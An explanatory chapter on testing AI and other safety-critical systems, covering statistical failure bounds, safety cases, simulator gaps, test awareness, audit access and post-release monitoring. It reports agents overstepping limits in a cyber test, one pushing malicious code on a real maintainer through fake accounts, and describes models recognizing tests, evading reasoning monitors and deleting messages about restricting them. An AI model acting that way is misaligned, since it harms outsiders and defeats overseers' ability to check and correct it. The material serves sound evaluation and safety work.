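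Random samples from real use can put an upper bound on *u*. If a tester examines 299 randomly chosen drives and all of them fall within the tested conditions, the zero-failure bound puts the share of drives outside those conditions below 1%, again with 95% confidence. This holds only while use stays the same, so it does not cover a new type of vehicle that appears next year. Attackers follow no fixed profile. If one input in a million makes the product fail, an attacker who finds it can send it every time.

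### Tests in a safety case

Because tests alone cannot support the strongest claims, makers combine them with other evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a product is safe enough for a stated use. SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that calls for 34 pieces of evidence. Borg and colleagues had to report the results of the picture and system tests and also justify the requirements for the network, the choice of training pictures and the training itself. The 25 passed scenarios support the claim that the complete product can brake when it should. The much larger picture tests are better evidence of how often the detector misses someone.

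A statistical bound can support one claim within such an argument, but the maker must also connect it to harm. Suppose a test shows that a monitor makes at most one wrong decision in a million. If it makes ten decisions a second, that still allows a wrong one about every 28 hours. To estimate the risk, the maker needs to know how many wrong decisions would lead to a crash and how severe the crashes would be. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that they do not make this connection in their examples.

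Littlewood and Strigini doubt that combining evidence can justify claims of extreme reliability, because each piece adds only a little. They suggest designing the wider system so that it does not need such reliable software. They cite British nuclear industry guidelines that never allowed assessors to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that required more protection had to have separate safety mechanisms. About 30,000 passed tests can demonstrate a failure rate of one in 10,000. Running that many is feasible if each test is short and the tester can sample realistic demands.

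The argument also needs updating. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats a vehicle's safety argument as something its makers keep revising across releases and during use. If a software update invalidates a bound, every claim that depends on that bound needs new evidence before the argument holds for the updated car.

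## Does a system behave in use as it did in the test?

Even when a tester samples cases properly and calculates the bound correctly, customers may see a different failure rate. They may use the product with different settings or in an environment that the test only simulated. A capable language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

### The tested configuration and the one people use

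Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on questions about how to vote. McQue (2026) reported in the NPR article *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that 14% of the October answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface.

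A developer interface lets a program send text to the model directly. A chatbot's website usually adds the company's own instructions, a web search and filters, any of which can change an answer about a polling place. Testers like the developer interface because a program can send thousands of questions through it, but the results may be more representative of other companies' products built on the model than of the website.

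The more questions the testers repeated, the more fully their "comparable" result answers Anthropic's objection. If a chatbot gets a third of 100 questions wrong through the developer interface and a third of 100 different questions wrong on the website, the 95% margin of error on the difference is 13 percentage points, so the website could still be much better. Sending the same 100 questions to both is more informative. If three answers are wrong only on the developer interface and three only on the website, the margin is about five points.

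A tester who needs the developer interface can repeat a random sample of the questions on the public product during the same days. The test report should list the model version, instructions, tools and filters for both the interface and the product, although the supplier may later update the model without notice.

### Tests with the safeguards off

Some tests use a configuration that the public never gets. AISI runs cybersecurity tests with the developers' misuse filters switched off, to find out what an attacker could do with a model. In July 2026 it had seven models search simulated networks for protected data, with access to the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

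In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, but the model kept trying until it reached its token limit, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

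AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, so Mythos 5 did not break out of its test environment. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions prohibited the intended solution. The faulty instructions do not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of scope in runs with correct instructions.

Switching off the filters removed a risk control, and nothing replaced it, although the agents could still act on the outside world. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access and is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run. In its later account of the investigation, AISI (2026) states that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

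Testers should check the barrier between the test environment and outside systems as they would any other risk control. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Running a harmless script before each test to try to reach an outside address would probably have exposed the error.

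For some customers, a test with the filters off resembles actual use. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 by invitation only, without the filters built into its public counterpart, Fable 5.

### Simulated roads and real ones

A driving simulator has to imitate light, sensors, tyres and other road users, and an error in any of them can change the result. In the IIHS tests, two real cars failed to slow for a dummy wearing reflective strips. A simulator that draws the strips as grey cloth, which doesn't reflect headlight beams back at the car, could miss this failure.

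*Mind the Gap!*, the self-driving software study mentioned earlier, compared a small physical car with a detailed simulated copy. Some test results carried over to the physical car, but the two still differed in important ways, even though the copy was faithful.

Testers can measure the gap for their own product by running the same scenes in the simulator and on a closed track. The table gives made-up results for 60 scenes that test an emergency brake with a dummy.

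| | Track: collision | Track: no collision |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator: collision | 12 | 8 |
| Simulator: no collision | 3 | 37 |

The simulator predicted the track result in 49 of the 60 scenes (82%). Twelve of its 20 collisions (60%) also happened on the track. Three of the 40 scenes without a simulated collision (7.5%) ended in a collision on the track.

Now suppose the testers run 10,000 more scenes in the simulator only, and 2% end in a collision. If the same percentages apply to these scenes, the expected collision rate on the track is

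0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 7.5% ≈ 8.6%

The estimated collision rate on the track is more than four times the simulated rate, mostly because of the three collisions that the simulator missed. With so few cases, the true value of the 7.5% figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%, so the rate on the track could be roughly 3% to 21%. More track runs, not more simulated scenes, would narrow this range, provided they include scenes that the brake passed in the simulator. Repeating only the simulated failures on the track cannot reveal the collisions that the simulator misses.

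### Surroundings that change a model's behaviour

A language model's surroundings are mostly text: its instructions, the documents it reads and the apparent aims of the people it works for. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* (April 2026) describes an experiment on how such details affect unsanctioned behaviour, such as deleting messages that propose restricting the AI. The researchers built 11 test environments and randomly varied 12 factors in them, keeping everything else fixed. They ran 23 models more than 600,000 times in total, an average of about 2,400 runs for each model in each environment.

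Six of the factors were strategic, meaning they changed what the model stood to gain or lose. Examples are whether people were monitoring it and whether their aims conflicted with its own. The other six included the date of the scenario and explicit instructions not to do anything people would disapprove of. Each group explained roughly half the changes in behaviour. This split depends on which factors the researchers chose, so the effects of individual factors are more informative.

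An explicit goal and a conflict of aims each raised the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. If the rate is 10% without the conflict, it rises to about 14% with it. Instructions to avoid misbehaviour or to consult people also had large effects. A company that tests an agent with one set of instructions and sells it with another should therefore expect a different failure rate.

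Different surroundings can even reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated test that AISI ran, modelled on its July incident. AISI's test has 100 scenarios, each starting with a summary of failed attempts at a cybersecurity task.

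| Test and what it counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: goes beyond the authorized target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: tries to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 7% | 32% |

Astra looks safer than Sol in OpenAI's figures but less safe in AISI's, so a customer who saw only one set would choose a different model depending on which it was. Both results can be correct because the tests count different actions, but neither gives the rate for a customer's own tasks.

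Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in the July runs on the real internet, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). In AISI's simulated test, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Sol in 7%. The simulation put the two models in the same order, but its rates were two to three times as high, even though it counted only the last stage of an attack. One likely reason is that every simulated run began after earlier attempts had failed.

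### Models that recognize a test

A car's pedestrian detector can't tell a test track from a street unless the pictures differ. A language model can reason about why it has been given a task, and tests contain many clues that they are tests. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes (isolated test environments) had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was, despite countermeasures. AISI also reported that month that all the models in another study could reliably tell the study's test scenarios from records of real use when asked to.

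Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish between a model treating its surroundings as simulated and a model detecting that testers are checking its conduct. In the first case, the model may attack a target it would leave alone in real use, so the test overstates the danger. The test understates the danger if the model behaves better than usual because it detects the check, which may happen in the second case.

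Containment can make the first kind more likely. In AISI's simulated test, another model generated a fake result for every command, so no action could reach a real person. GPT-6 Astra stated that these results were fabricated in 89% of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%. Astra's 32% attack rate may therefore differ from its rate on a real network, although the attacks also broke the rules of the simulated task.

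The second kind makes it hard to tell whether newer models are safer. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, while Claude models released after it did so in 0% to 1%. The later models also mentioned much more often that the task might be a test of their conduct. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training partly explains the difference, while AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognized the test.

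OpenAI's models show a similar trend. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, gave more signs of detecting that it was in a test, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026, quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). OpenAI had already cautioned, in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

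### What remarks about testing show

During the July incident, Mythos 5 wrote that the maintainer it was attacking was a simulated "persona". The obvious explanation for the attack is that the model took him for part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by changing the information available to the model.

On long tasks, the software periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it about the situation.

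With about four pieces of added information, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. After the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25. The model continued the attack even with far more information than it usually needed to call an attack harmful, so a mistaken belief about the maintainer is not enough to explain the attack.

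The model's arguments were also one-sided. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that he was not, although many human programmers use such assistants. All 15 kinds of invalid argument that the researchers listed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that lets a task continue, but they lacked the training records to check.

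The size of the gap between what models say and what they do depends on the question. When the researchers asked whether attacking would harm a real person, six of the seven models compared often attacked despite answering yes. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap. These experiments were simulated, which may have affected some of the details.

A model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Mythos 5 mentioned that its conduct might be under test in only 2% of its runs, but when asked afterwards, it identified this purpose in 45% of cases. The 45% figure may overstate how often it recognized the test during the task, because the question invites the model to look for a purpose.

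A model's remark that it is in a simulation does not show that it is in one. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often such remarks appeared in the company's real internal use. They recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model described its surroundings as simulated. Good behaviour from a model that mentions a test deserves less weight, because the model might act differently when nothing suggests a test.

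Testers have to vary the signs of a test to find out whether recognizing it changes a model's behaviour. They can give the model the same task many times, add the signs to a random half of the runs and compare how often it misbehaves in each half. If it misbehaves in 5% of runs with the signs and 20% without them, recognizing the test affects its behaviour. If the rates are equal, either the signs make no difference or the model had already recognized the test from something else.

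### How much access testers need

Black-box tests can't show why Mythos 5 attacked, and this kind of limit is central to a dispute about outside audits. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need access to more than a system's inputs and outputs. With access to the model's internals, auditors can run stronger attacks, study how the model produces its outputs and retrain it to reveal behaviour that its refusals hide. With documents about training and deployment, they can examine the development process and design better-targeted tests.

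*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box tests give concrete evidence about the specific system, work with any kind of model, are easy to repeat and carry less risk for the developer than deeper access. Outsiders can also often run them without the maker's help, as the IIHS did with cars, but developers can choose who gets access to internals and on what terms.

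The two positions are compatible, since something can be necessary without being sufficient. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* goes too far when it describes black-box results as guaranteed to match behaviour in practice. The election test shows that results may depend on the interface, and AISI's results show that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. The case for black-box testing is strongest when the tester uses the public product as an ordinary customer would.

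What a tester needs to see depends on the question.

| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| How often does the chatbot give voters a wrong deadline? | Questions and answers on the public product |
| Were the filters on during the test? | Configuration records |
| Did the agent solve the task or cheat? | Logs of its actions |
| Did the model mention a test while working? | Its full written reasoning |
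| Can retraining bring back an ability that the model refuses to use? | Access to retrain the model |
| Did the developers train on the test cases? | Training data and records |

The AI Security Institute's own work shows why logs matter. In its published capability tests, the institute reviews the transcripts by hand to make sure that cheating has not inflated the scores. Järviniemi and colleagues had the models' full written reasoning and called it crucial to understanding the July incident. But that reasoning is itself model output, and they had no independent way to verify it.

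### What monitoring after release adds

Monitoring after release covers the real configuration, surroundings and users, including changes in the operational profile, and far more cases than a test can. If an agent fails once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 3,000 tasks has only a 3% chance of revealing the fault. Customers who give the agent a million tasks a month will see about ten failures a month.

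A maker can use part of this traffic to check the test result. Suppose an agent failed 2% of its tasks before release, and people now judge 300 random tasks a week by the same criteria. If the failure rate is still 2%, they should find about six failures a week, and 15 or more in fewer than one week in 500. If they do find 15, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the maker has to find out whether the product, its users or their tasks have changed.

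Finding rare, serious failures requires searching the whole record, and even that can miss some. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but overlooked a group of runs with internet access. It found the fourth in August 2026, seven months after it happened. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Most of these transcripts came from testing and training, but a company searching customers' records would face the same problem of scale.

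Monitors that read only a model's reasoning can miss incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an incident because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. OpenAI found that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade such monitors, mainly when testers instructed them to. Monitoring should therefore also cover actions, such as new accounts, payments and network connections. AISI discovered the July incident because its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

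That alert came on 28 July, up to three days after the unauthorized activity began, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour. Monitoring after release likewise detects many failures only after they happen, so the maker needs a quick way to switch off a feature or return to an earlier version. The maker can also turn each confirmed failure into a test case for the next release.
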